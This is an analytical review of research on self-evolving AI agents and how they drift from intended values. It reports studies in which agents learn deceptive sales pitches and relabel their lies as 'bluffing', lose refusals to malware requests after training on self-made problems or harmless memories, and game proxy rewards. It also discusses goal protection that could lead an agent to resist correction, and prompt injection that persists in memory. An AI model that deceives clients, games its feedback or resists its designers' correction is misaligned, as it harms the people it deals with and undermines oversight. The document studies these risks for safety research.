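# Self-Evolving AI Agents and Alignment in Adversarial Deployment

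## What self-evolving agents are and what counts as divergence

A self-evolving agent is a program that is built around a large language model and changes itself based on the results of its previous actions. It may rewrite its own instructions, add to its memory, write new tools or retrain its model, even after release, while people are relying on it. Safety researchers study whether such agents keep behaving as their designers intended, especially when changes are kept or discarded based on task success and someone other than the designers has a stake in what succeeds.

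A scenario from *Evolving Deception* (2026), by Ying, Dai and colleagues, shows the difficulty. A clothing brand wants a developer to build an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Two agents bid for the job. One represents a junior developer who would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, the other a senior architect who could finish in 10 days but wants $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders write. If the junior's agent honestly offers 21 days and loses, it receives the result and the client's comments, is asked to work out why it lost and propose a better strategy, and rewrites its pitch. The new pitch might offer a basic shop in 14 days and the stock management a week later, or it might promise everything in 14 days. *Evolving Deception* uses 50 such contests to test which kind of pitch agents adopt.

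### Four parts and one cycle of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four changeable parts, which they write together as θ:

- The model is the neural network whose weights turn text into more text. An agent changes it by training, for instance by inventing programming problems, attempting them and adjusting its weights on the results.
- Memory is what the agent carries over from earlier tasks. A coding agent can boil its past attempts down to a few strategies and read them before it starts on the next bug.
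- Tools are pieces of code that the agent can call. An agent that has to unpack an archive file may write a small function for the job and keep it for next time.
- The workflow is the order in which the steps run. An agent that used to write one answer might switch to writing three and picking among them.

This list has no separate entry for the agent's written instructions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, group them with memory because both work only as text that the model reads. Ying and colleagues call such instructions a textual policy, and the junior bidder changes this part of the agent.

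One cycle of change has the form

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent saw and did, r is the feedback it got, and f, the evolution function, is whatever procedure turns all this into the next version, θ′. For the junior bidder, θ is the model plus the instructions behind the first pitch. The record τ holds its own bid and its rival's, and r is the loss with the client's comments. The function f runs in two steps: the model writes an analysis of why the bid failed, then rewrites the instructions in the light of that analysis. The result, θ′, has the same weights, tools and workflow as before and different instructions, and the next bid starts from there. Whoever designs the agent looks for an f that makes total success over a long run of tasks as large as possible. In some systems f is itself partly inside θ, so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure by which it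 changes.

Researchers disagree about how much a person may supervise a self-evolving agent's changes. Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if some signal of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. This definition excludes a chatbot with fixed weights, a memory that just stores everything, and a model that people retrain from human ratings. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which studies changes to everything around a fixed model, allows human approval. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls full autonomy an aspiration rather than the current norm.

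The choice of definition affects which experiments count. In the experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents keep a list of every past decision and its reward, and read it before deciding again. On a strict reading, this is the undirected accumulation that Lin and colleagues rule out, although they cite alignment tipping as a confirmed danger of self-evolution. A looser definition seems more useful, where an agent qualifies if it changes any of its four parts based on its past interactions.

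### What training gives the agent, and why it may not last

After pretraining, a language model continues the text it is given. Developers then train it further to behave the way they want, and experiments on self-evolution often use two methods for this.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer in each pair. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A setting called β controls how far the trained model may move from the frozen copy.

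Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains on scores instead of pairs. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a rule scores each answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Han and colleagues, for example, gave one point for a correct answer and half a point more for using a coding tool.

Both methods leave tendencies in the weights. The model's output depends on the weights and on the text in front of it, and self-evolution keeps changing that text. Han and colleagues treat the trained tendency as a prior belief in favour of following the rules. On this view, each entry in the agent's history where breaking the rules benefited the agent is evidence against that belief, until the agent switches to breaking them. This can happen without any change to the weights. If the agent also retrains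 its model, it can overwrite the tendency directly. β limits how far the model strays only during DPO training. Afterwards, nothing keeps the agent near its released version unless somebody builds such a limit into f.

### What "unconstrained" leaves out

Self-evolution is unconstrained when measured success alone decides which changes stay. This requires two conditions. The feedback has no term for intended values, meaning the norms and aims that the designers meant the agent to keep to, whether or not anyone measures them. And nothing checks a change against those values before it becomes a lasting part of the agent. The junior bidder meets both conditions, because its r records whether the client chose it and its new instructions take effect whatever they contain. The only difference between the staged delivery and the false promise that affects f is how often each wins.

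In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) represent the missing check as a separate condition, c. In their version of the loop, an agent proposes several candidate changes, and each gets a usefulness score, û. Each change must also meet c, the safety and authorisation evidence required before it may persist. They write that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". A pitch that won once has been shown to work, but that doesn't give the agent permission to use it on every later client. They also concede that c covers only the requirements somebody wrote into it, so real systems will be constrained to varying degrees, seldom completely.

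A stricter performance test does not fill the gap. Wei and colleagues propose testing each candidate revision on tasks that played no part in producing it, and accepting it only if the results show, with high probability, that it beats the current version. This guards well against flukes, but if the score counts won bids, the rule will accept a revision that reliably wins them by lying, and with stronger statistical support than a weaker test would give.

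Self-rewriting may be fairly harmless on its own. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models wrote and revised their own standing instructions, starting from an empty page, in 54 runs with no rival and no outside score. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the instructions, and the core values persisted even through a run of 101 versions. The finding covers only the wording of the instructions, not what the models did under them, and the study had no competitive condition for comparison. Still, it gives some reason to look for the source of any harm in the process that selects the changes.

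### Rivals and attackers

An adversarial deployment environment is a setting in which other parties gain from the agent's loss or try to steer it. The senior architect's agent is a rival that gains when the junior's agent loses. It never touches the junior agent's instructions, but its bids change which pitches win, and the junior agent's own evolution function then changes the agent in response. A rival like this may be honest, and a security filter would find nothing to block.

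Attackers want to influence the agent itself, and might do so by hiding a command in a web page or message that the agent will read (prompt injection). Lin and colleagues point out that with a fixed agent, the damage ends when the session resets. A self-evolving agent may write the planted text into memory, train on it or build it into a tool, so the effect remains after the attacker leaves.

One party can be both, and an agent can also go wrong when neither is present. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody asked for, because refunds have correlated with good ratings.

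### Drift and the problems it resembles

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour across versions, away from its intended values, so judging it requires comparing at least two versions. If the junior bidder's first pitch gave 21 days and its second falsely gave 14, the agent has drifted. The second pitch alone would show that the agent lied, but not whether the lie came from drift.

Other papers use the word differently. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), "alignment drift" unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions, none of which looks unusual by itself, whereas the bidder needs only a single rewrite. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates "goal drift", in which an agent strays from its instructed goal within one long run, without changing to a new version. Drift within a run and drift between versions overlap in practice. In the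 stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their goal under pressure but often abandoned it when they started from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An agent that saves its history and reads it back later could pass drift on to itself in the same way. *Agent Drift* (2026) treats such decline as something that can happen without retraining, so anyone who monitors only the weights can easily miss it.

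Drift in a self-evolving agent resembles some better-known problems. In a jailbreak, a user finds wording that gets a fixed model to do what it normally refuses, but the model is unchanged in the next conversation. In reward hacking during training, a model exploits a loophole in the training score while the developers still run the process. The "deployment-time reward hacking" that Shao and colleagues describe works in much the same way, but the score is whatever clients and customers happen to reward after release. In deceptive alignment, a model would have its own aims during training and hide them to get through, whereas a drifting agent may have had no hidden aims when it was released. Research on recursive self-improvement is about how far and how fast capability can grow when AI systems build their successors, but an agent can drift without becoming more capable. Wei and colleagues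 link their work to that research, but they use "self-evolution" for the process of change and "self-improvement" only for a gain demonstrated by comparison.

### Bluffs, authorised lies and plain decline

Poker players know the game permits bluffing, so an agent that learns to bluff better there has done what its designers wanted without compromising any intended value. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, an agent built on the model Kimi-K2 extended this reasoning to business. It acknowledged giving misleading information about its alternatives, then classed this as "bluffing", a standard practice in bargaining. That label does little to settle whether the behavior was acceptable. A poker bluff is acceptable because the other players agreed to a game that includes it, whereas a shop owner who plans a launch around a promised date has not agreed to be misled.

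Legitimate state can also become unsafe, as Chen and colleagues observe, when an agent reuses it beyond the conditions that made it legitimate. Suppose the poker agent stores its bluffing strategy as general advice on how to win, and later applies it to clients. This counts as drift, even though nothing in the agent's memory was objectionable when the agent stored it.

A lie is harder to classify when the principal, the party the agent acts for, has authorised it. Ying and colleagues ran their contests under two sets of instructions, one of which told the agent that it may misrepresent its attributes, costs or capabilities if this helps to secure the deal. If the designers themselves wrote that permission and meant it, a lie under it does not depart from intended values, though it still wrongs the client, and the people who gave the instruction are to blame. But the company that trained the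 model is often not the business that deploys it. If the developer meant the model to be honest with third parties and the business permits lying, the lie still departs from intended values as long as "the designers" means the developer. Anyone who claims to have found divergence in such a case has to specify whose values they mean.

The other set of instructions only asked the agent to highlight its strengths and persuade the client. They did not mention lying, which does not mean they allowed it, so a false promise here is a failure of values. Whether it is also drift depends on how often the earlier version lied. The agents lied in most sessions before they had rewritten anything, so only an increase over that rate counts as drift.

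An agent can also simply get worse at its task. Han and colleagues showed their GRPO-trained model easy arithmetic problems, which it could solve without its coding tool, and then tested it on hard ones. After five easy problems it used the tool far less, and its accuracy on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes procedural drift, in which an agent's skills decay as it reinforces poor routines, from goal drift, in which its behaviour moves away from its original instructions. The mathematics agent looks like a case of procedural drift. It has misevolved in Shao and colleagues' sense, which covers any unintended change with undesirable results, but it has not lost a value in the way that a newly dishonest bidder has. Han and colleagues count the result as lost alignment because they had trained the model to prefer the tool.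 The result is decent evidence that experience can override a trained preference, but weaker evidence that experience would override a trained moral constraint.

Some changes are too superficial to count as decline. In Stroganov's longest run, GPT-4o justified its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic" and "Innovative" for "Pioneering". A drift measure that responds to any difference between versions would flag these swaps.

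The line between skill and value also depends on the agent's job. A hospital agent that stops checking doses because the last few hundred were fine has decayed in the same way as the mathematics agent. But the hospital agent's designers presumably intended checking to be a duty, so its loss is also a failure of values.

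## Why learning from success can work against intended values

If dishonest pitches win more bids than honest ones, a procedure that keeps whatever wins will keep the dishonest ones. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent malfunctioning. The argument that a self-evolving agent will drift toward dishonesty has five premises, and a remedy can work by making any one of them false.

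### The argument in five premises

1. The agent keeps a change because the change improved its measured success. An admission gate attacks this premise, because it holds a change back until the change passes a separate check. So does a person who has to approve each change.
2. Some act that breaks an intended norm scores higher than the best act that respects it. Ying and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wins no bids until it turns to deception, and then wins with the same abilities as before. Detection, penalties and loss of reputation lower what the breach earns.
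3. The agent can find that act. Designers can put some acts out of reach by restricting the agent's tools, and training can make the agent unlikely to try others.
4. Nothing in the update counts the breach as a cost. Designers can add a term for honesty to the feedback, or hope that the model itself objects when it rewrites its instructions.
5. Changes persist, and later versions build on them. Resets, rollbacks to an earlier version and deletion of memory entries all attack this premise.

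If all five conditions hold, the agent eventually tries the norm-breaking act, the act outscores the honest alternatives, and the update keeps it. The next version starts from there, so the agent has drifted.

The argument also assumes that the released version does not already commit the breach as often as it can, and that the agent gets enough results to learn that the breach makes success more likely.

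The argument probably depends most on premise 2. The other premises describe how people build self-evolving agents, while premise 2 describes the agent's environment. In a market where lying reliably fails, the same procedure would make the agent more honest.

### When a score can be gamed

Premise 2 is an instance of a general problem: raising a score can lower the thing that the score stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. In their setting, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for the total it earns under the proxy, the score that stands in for the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

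J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent that moves from π′ to π then improves its score and does worse by the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but safe, because a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worth less to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

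The robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. The main theorem is about much larger sets of policies, which contain an open set. Roughly, this means that one can change the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank all the policies identically. A score that omits something that matters to the ranking can therefore always be gamed somewhere in the set.

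The proof relies on a policy's total reward being a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less, and the results are added up. Each reward function is therefore linear in these visit frequencies and increases fastest in one fixed direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visit frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change. The result holds even among policies whose score is within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

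The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, all situations reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward and still can't be gamed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this finite result by requiring that the visit frequencies not all lie on one line. It also shows that the same kind of misranking occurs when the reward is right but the agent's model of the world is wrong, and that in this case there is no guarantee even for a finite set of policies. This would matter for an agent that rehearses its pitches on a simulated client.

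The theorem supports premise 2 less than it might seem to, because it shows only that the reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Premise 2 requires a breach to score higher than the best honest act. The misranked pair may also be irrelevant in practice. A reward counts as hackable even if the policy it wrongly scores low is one that solves climate change, and Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

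It's also unclear whether the theorem applies to language agents. An agent that rewrites its instructions chooses from a finite set of texts, because their length is limited, so some safe proxy exists, though there is no reason to think it is the number of bids won. An agent that retrains its weights can change its probabilities smoothly, but a network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of situation and action, so the policies it can reach form a surface with no volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set where gaming is possible and one where it isn't. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a partial score is safe just because everything in it is correct, but it doesn't show that a particular agent will go wrong.

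*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a weaker definition of reward hacking that is closer to what drift means. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. If the base policy is the released version of the agent, hacking means that the agent has become worse than the version its designers approved.

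Wang and Huang (2026) use an economic model to make a more direct argument. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are measured. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation drives the agent, rather than the designers' aims it has internalised. The agent gives a measured aspect the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward it earns and w is its worth to the designers. An unmeasured aspect gets only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured aspects therefore get less effort than the designers would want, except where the designers would want none.

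Suppose the junior bidder divides its effort between persuasion, which the score measures, and accuracy, which it doesn't. Assume that both are worth 1 to the designers, that persuasion earns a reward of 1, and that quality grows with the square root of effort. The designers would want an even split, but the agent puts 39% of its effort into accuracy when λ is 0.2 and only 20% when λ is 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that internalised norms reduce the distortion without removing it. The model also produces neglect rather than lying, since the bidder merely stops checking its dates. For premise 2 to hold, a false date must also win more than a true one.

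### When deception spreads through a population

Whether a dishonest strategy lasts depends on what it earns once others use it too. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the relevant concept in 1973 to study conflict between animals. Write E(S,T) for the payoff to a player of strategy S who meets a player of strategy T. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if every other strategy T falls short of it in one of two ways:

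- E(T,S) < E(S,S). A rare newcomer does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself.
- E(T,S) = E(S,S), but E(T,T) < E(S,T). The newcomer does equally well against the majority, but loses ground as soon as newcomers start to meet each other.

Here is an invented example. An honest bid earns 0.40 on average. A deceptive bid earns 0.60 if the client doesn't notice, and loses 1 if the client catches the lie. With a detection rate of p, deception earns

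0.60(1 − p) − p = 0.60 − 1.6p

At 10% detection this comes to 0.44, slightly more than honesty. At 12.5% the two break even.

Now take a large population of pitches in which each kind grows in proportion to its payoff, and start with 10% deceptive ones. At 10% detection, each update multiplies the ratio of deceptive to honest pitches by 0.44/0.40, or 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so it has to grow ninefold before half the pitches are deceptive, which takes about 24 updates. The speed depends heavily on the detection rate:

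| Detection rate | Payoff of deception | Updates until half the pitches are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 24 |
| 12% | 0.408 | 111 |
| 12.5% | 0.40 | never (the share stays at 10%) |
| 15% | 0.36 | never (the share falls) |

In this example, a bidder's payoff doesn't depend on what its rival does. Deception is evolutionarily stable when detection is below 12.5%, because a rare honest bidder earns 0.40 while the deceivers around it earn more. Honesty is stable above 12.5%, and neither strategy is stable at exactly 12.5%.

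Real clients would probably become warier as lies became common. Suppose the detection rate rises linearly from 5% when almost nobody lies to 20% when everybody does. Deception then spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common, so the population settles at half honest and half deceptive, and neither pure strategy is stable. Ying and colleagues describe the deception in their contests as an evolutionarily stable strategy. By definition, this means that a rare honest bidder among deceivers does worse than the deceivers do, which is a stronger claim than that agents tend to become deceptive when they rewrite themselves.

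A single agent can also change much faster than a population, or on much less evidence. At 20% detection, deception earns only 0.28 on average, clearly less than honesty. But an agent that tries three deceptive bids has a 51% chance of escaping detection every time, in which case it will have averaged 0.60. If it rewrites its instructions at that point, it adopts a strategy that earns less in the long run. Rare, heavy penalties therefore do little to deter an agent that learns from only a few results.

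### The argument from isolation

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, similar to Reddit, which opened in January 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as a case study in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, where they claim that no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time. They argue that agents lose their norms because nothing refreshes those norms, an explanation that doesn't depend on bad behaviour being rewarded.

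The proof begins with an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, which represents how agents would behave if they met human safety standards. A society is isolated if, given its present state, its next state doesn't depend on π*. In such a society, everything the agents know about human standards comes from their initial training. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing a message can't add information about its source, so the society's information about π* can never increase.

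The second step explains why it would fall. In each round, the agents train on N samples of their own output. If a behaviour has probability q, the chance that none of the samples contains it is (1 − q)ᴺ. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand outputs, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request, a round of 1,000 samples contains no example 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that whenever the samples contain nothing like a behaviour, it loses a fixed fraction of its probability, apart from a small error term. Over many rounds, rare safe behaviours fade and the distance from π* grows.

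This falls well short of proving that safety is impossible. The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so the decline comes entirely from the second step, where the crucial claim is an assumption. The formal result is only that isolated evolution "typically" moves toward degradation. The measure of safety is also odd, because it gets worse both when unsafe outputs become more likely and when the agents keep to a narrow range of safe answers. An agent that declined every dangerous request in the same words could count as less safe than one with a varied style.

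The proof also assumes that agents train only on the latest round of output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that a similar decline in models trained on their own text no longer occurs if the original human data stay in the training mix as synthetic data accumulate. An isolated society could do the same with a fixed archive of approved examples, so that its agents train on rare safe behaviours in every round without new contact with people. The forgetting therefore seems to come from discarding old examples rather than from isolation itself.

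Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One system retrained its weights on questions it set itself, and another kept summaries of conversations in memory. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using text optimised to break through refusals. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell in both systems, and more steeply in the one with memory. This is some evidence of decay, but the agents were already giving quite harmful answers at the start. The experiment also had no matching system that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

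Moltbook is a poor example of isolation. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), people can't post there directly, but they can operate through their AI assistants. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how often they did. The agents wake on a regular schedule, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person stepped in. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% looked human-influenced, 15.3% looked autonomous, and 29.9% were ambiguous. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Wang and colleagues had attributed an invented lobster religion and calls to overthrow humanity to a lack of human feedback, but Li traced religion-founding and anti-human manifestos mostly to agents that people were probably prompting. Timing is indirect evidence, but it seems clear that evidence from Moltbook can't confirm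 a theorem about closed systems.

The isolation premise fits agents that deal with outsiders even less well. A client's complaint that a shop arrived a week late carries information about human standards, and if the junior bidder's next version depends on that complaint, the theorem doesn't apply. The bidder still isn't necessarily safe, because it can just as well learn from outside feedback that false dates win bids. An agent in a competitive market might learn to lie much sooner than an isolated agent might forget to be honest.

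Wang and colleagues mainly propose breaking the isolation with an outside verifier that filters the data before each update. The verifier has to be independent, because their proof holds even when the agents filter their own output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that train on programs they have written: a useful outside check can slow the decline, but a check that accepts everything the model produces has the same effect as no check.

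### Trained norms and repeated dealings

Developers might reply that training has already made the agent honest, so it will never try the lie or will give it up even if it gains from lying. This objection to premises 3 and 4 is somewhat persuasive. In the bidding example, with a 10% chance of detection, a lie gains only 0.04 more than honesty. The agent stays honest if its reluctance to lie counts as a loss of 0.05 when it rewrites its instructions. As late as 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

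But how strong the reluctance must be depends on the environment. Without any detection, the lie gains 0.20, and the same reluctance is far too weak. Rarely trying to lie also gives limited protection. An agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a false promise on each bid has a 63% chance of making at least one in its next 1,000 bids. One success may not make the agent lie regularly, but it can stay in memory as an example of what works.

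A larger difficulty is that self-evolution can change the norm itself. Wang and Huang's λ is fixed, whereas a self-evolving agent may give the evaluation more weight as its record of rewards grows. Han and colleagues report that the benefits of alignment training erode rapidly in their simulations. Trained norms probably hold where breaking them brings little reward and the update can't weaken them, but relying on them elsewhere without testing would be a mistake.

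Another objection, this time to premise 2, is that honesty earns more in the long run because clients come back. The difference can be large. Suppose that after each job the client offers another with probability δ, but never returns after catching a lie. Over the whole relationship, honesty earns 0.40/(1 − δ), while deception with a 10% chance of detection per job earns 0.44/(1 − 0.9δ). Honesty earns more when δ is above one half. If δ is 0.9, honesty earns 4.0, against about 2.3 for deception.

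This protection weakens quickly when lies are hard to detect. If only 2% of lies are detected, honesty is the better strategy only when the client returns more than about 95% of the time. Many agents will also serve clients they never meet again, or work under a name that their operator can replace. Li found that autonomous agents on Moltbook returned each other's contact 23 times less often than people do in social networks, which hints at how weak relations between agents can be. But a discussion forum may be a poor guide to dealings between contractors and their clients.

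Repeated dealings also help only if the evolution function takes them into account. If the bidder receives feedback and rewrites itself immediately after each contest, its record includes the won bid but not the client who fails to return six months later. The designers would have to trace that loss back to the lie and include it in the feedback. Otherwise, the agent will learn to lie even when honesty is the better strategy.

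Honesty also does not return easily once deception is common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. A population that plays tit for tat can resist a few players who always defect, but a population of constant defectors can also resist a few tit-for-tat players, because those few rarely meet anyone who cooperates. A market that starts honest may therefore stay honest under conditions in which a dishonest market would not become honest.

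### Goal protection and better feedback

A more capable agent might resist drift. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future version with different goals would do less to achieve them, so the agent has a reason to reject the change. If the bidder really valued honesty, it would refuse a change that made it stop valuing honesty.

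This argument is hard to apply to current self-evolving agents because it depends on an agent having a coherent goal, noticing when a change would alter it, and controlling whether the change takes effect. In unconstrained self-evolution, changes don't need the earlier version's approval. A change of values may also be hard to recognise. The bidder's new instructions might only recommend "confident delivery estimates", which looks like a change of tactics. Ying and colleagues found that agents increasingly justified or reinterpreted their own deception as they evolved, which would make a change of values even harder for them to notice.

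Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which a system would modify its own goals. For instance, an agent facing blackmail might gain by making itself visibly unable to care about the threat. He also called goal protection a drive only in the sense of a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A procedure that selects for success could well counteract this tendency without anyone having planned it.

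Even where the argument works, goal protection only helps if the agent protects the right goal. If an agent meant to value honesty with clients has come to value winning bids instead, it would protect that goal and might resist its designers when they tried to correct it, making the drift permanent.

The most practical objection is that designers can close the gap by improving the feedback. The bidding example supports this, because feedback can favour honesty even if clients don't catch every lie. If they catch 15% of lies instead of 10%, deception stops being an advantage and begins to die out.

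There is also formal support under weaker definitions of success. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition from *Correlated Proxies* and proves that its repaired rewards satisfy it. A policy that maximises a repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, whose stricter definition rules out every misranked pair of policies. For many purposes, it would be enough for an agent never to become worse than the version its designers released.

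But a check on one kind of lie may only redirect the agent to another. If clients catch 20% of false dates and 5% of false references, deception about references still yields 0.52. Wang and Huang argue that this problem grows as agents gain tools, because tools interact. Suppose each tool adds one thing to check, and a fifth of all pairs of tools each add one more. Ten tools then give 19 things to check, and 40 tools give 196. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53% to 20%. A self-evolving agent that writes its own tools could reach those numbers without anyone planning the checks. Wang and Huang also conclude that gaming gets worse without bound, but their main proof shows only that some distortion exists. It doesn't show that distortion grows with the share of things left unchecked, and some of those things may hardly matter.

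Better feedback may also come too late. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that edits that improve an agent's performance can make it worse at learning from later corrections. Standard guarantees that a learner will generalise from a limited number of examples require a limit on how complex the learner can become. If an agent can expand itself without limit, it may no longer generalise from a finite set of corrections. The bidder might then respond to a complaint about a false delivery date by taking more care with dates for clothing brands while still inventing them for everyone else.

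## How agents drift through their own experience and by imitation

An agent can drift even if nobody attacks it. Much of the evidence comes from two studies. Shao and colleagues (September 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) let agents get better at ordinary tasks such as fixing software, then checked whether they had become more willing to do harm. Han and colleagues (October 2025, revised February 2026) trained models to prefer one behaviour, then gave them experience that favoured another.

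In several of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the agents evolved only on ordinary work, so no breach could improve their score. They still became less safe as a side effect of getting better at the work. This kind of drift requires only that changes persist and that the update doesn't factor in safety, so it can happen even if premise 2, that some breach outscores the best honest act, is false.

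### Training on self-made problems

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which one model invents programming problems and solves them, without any outside data. The method checks the answers by running the code in Python, and it also rewards the model for inventing problems it can learn from. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the original Qwen2.5 models, using two sets of harmful requests. HarmBench has 400 requests of many kinds, and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and spyware. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that a model declines.

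| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench, before and after | Refusal rate on malware requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malware requests to refusing one. On two other sets of harmful requests, safety fell by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points across all four models. The researchers repeated the training of the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten. Safety trended downward over the run, and the researchers describe the damage as cumulative.

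These models weren't very safe to begin with, however. The two general models started as base models, which normally haven't been trained to refuse, and the coding models initially refused only about a third of malware requests. The experiment also can't show that letting the models choose their own problems caused the harm, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of human-written code. Earlier research they cite had found that ordinary further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it.

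They found a similar decline in SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on increasingly difficult tasks set by a second model. Across 140 test cases, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in cases involving CAPTCHAs.

Some of this increase comes from the agent becoming more competent. In one phishing case, the original agent avoided the dangerous button only because it got stuck after clicking on a text box. The trained agent knew how to finish the task and clicked the button. In other cases, the original agent had explicitly refused a harmful instruction that the trained agent carried out, which is a loss of a norm. The overall figures count both kinds of case together.

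### A memory of harmless work

A more worrying result came from SE-Agent, which at first refused almost everything. It distils strategies from its past attempts at a task without changing its model's weights. Shao and colleagues built it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and had it work through 50 real software bugs for three rounds. They then gave it the 160 malware requests with and without the distilled strategies in its prompt.

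With the memory, it refused 87 of the 160 harmful requests (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%). Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it carried out, rose from 0.6% (one request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the remaining 40 cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

The two tests differed in their prompts as well as in the agent's memory. The second prompt was longer and included an instruction to use the agent's strategies to complete the current task. A long prompt with an instruction to complete the task might weaken a model's refusals whatever the strategies contain.

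Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested part of this explanation. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and retrieved the three most relevant items before each step of a new task. The researchers then replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on harmful web tasks:

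| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible. The household results were noisier. The longer instructions moved some models by two or three points in either direction, but experience still produced the highest attack success rate for every model. In a related setup where the memory stayed fixed after collection, all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe on all three of their test sets.

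They also read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response unsafe. The retrieved items usually described how to carry out steps, such as opening a container and placing something in it, or lighting a flame. These steps are harmless by themselves, but a record of completed tasks contains many examples of going ahead and none of declining. Retrieving more items at once made the agents even less safe.

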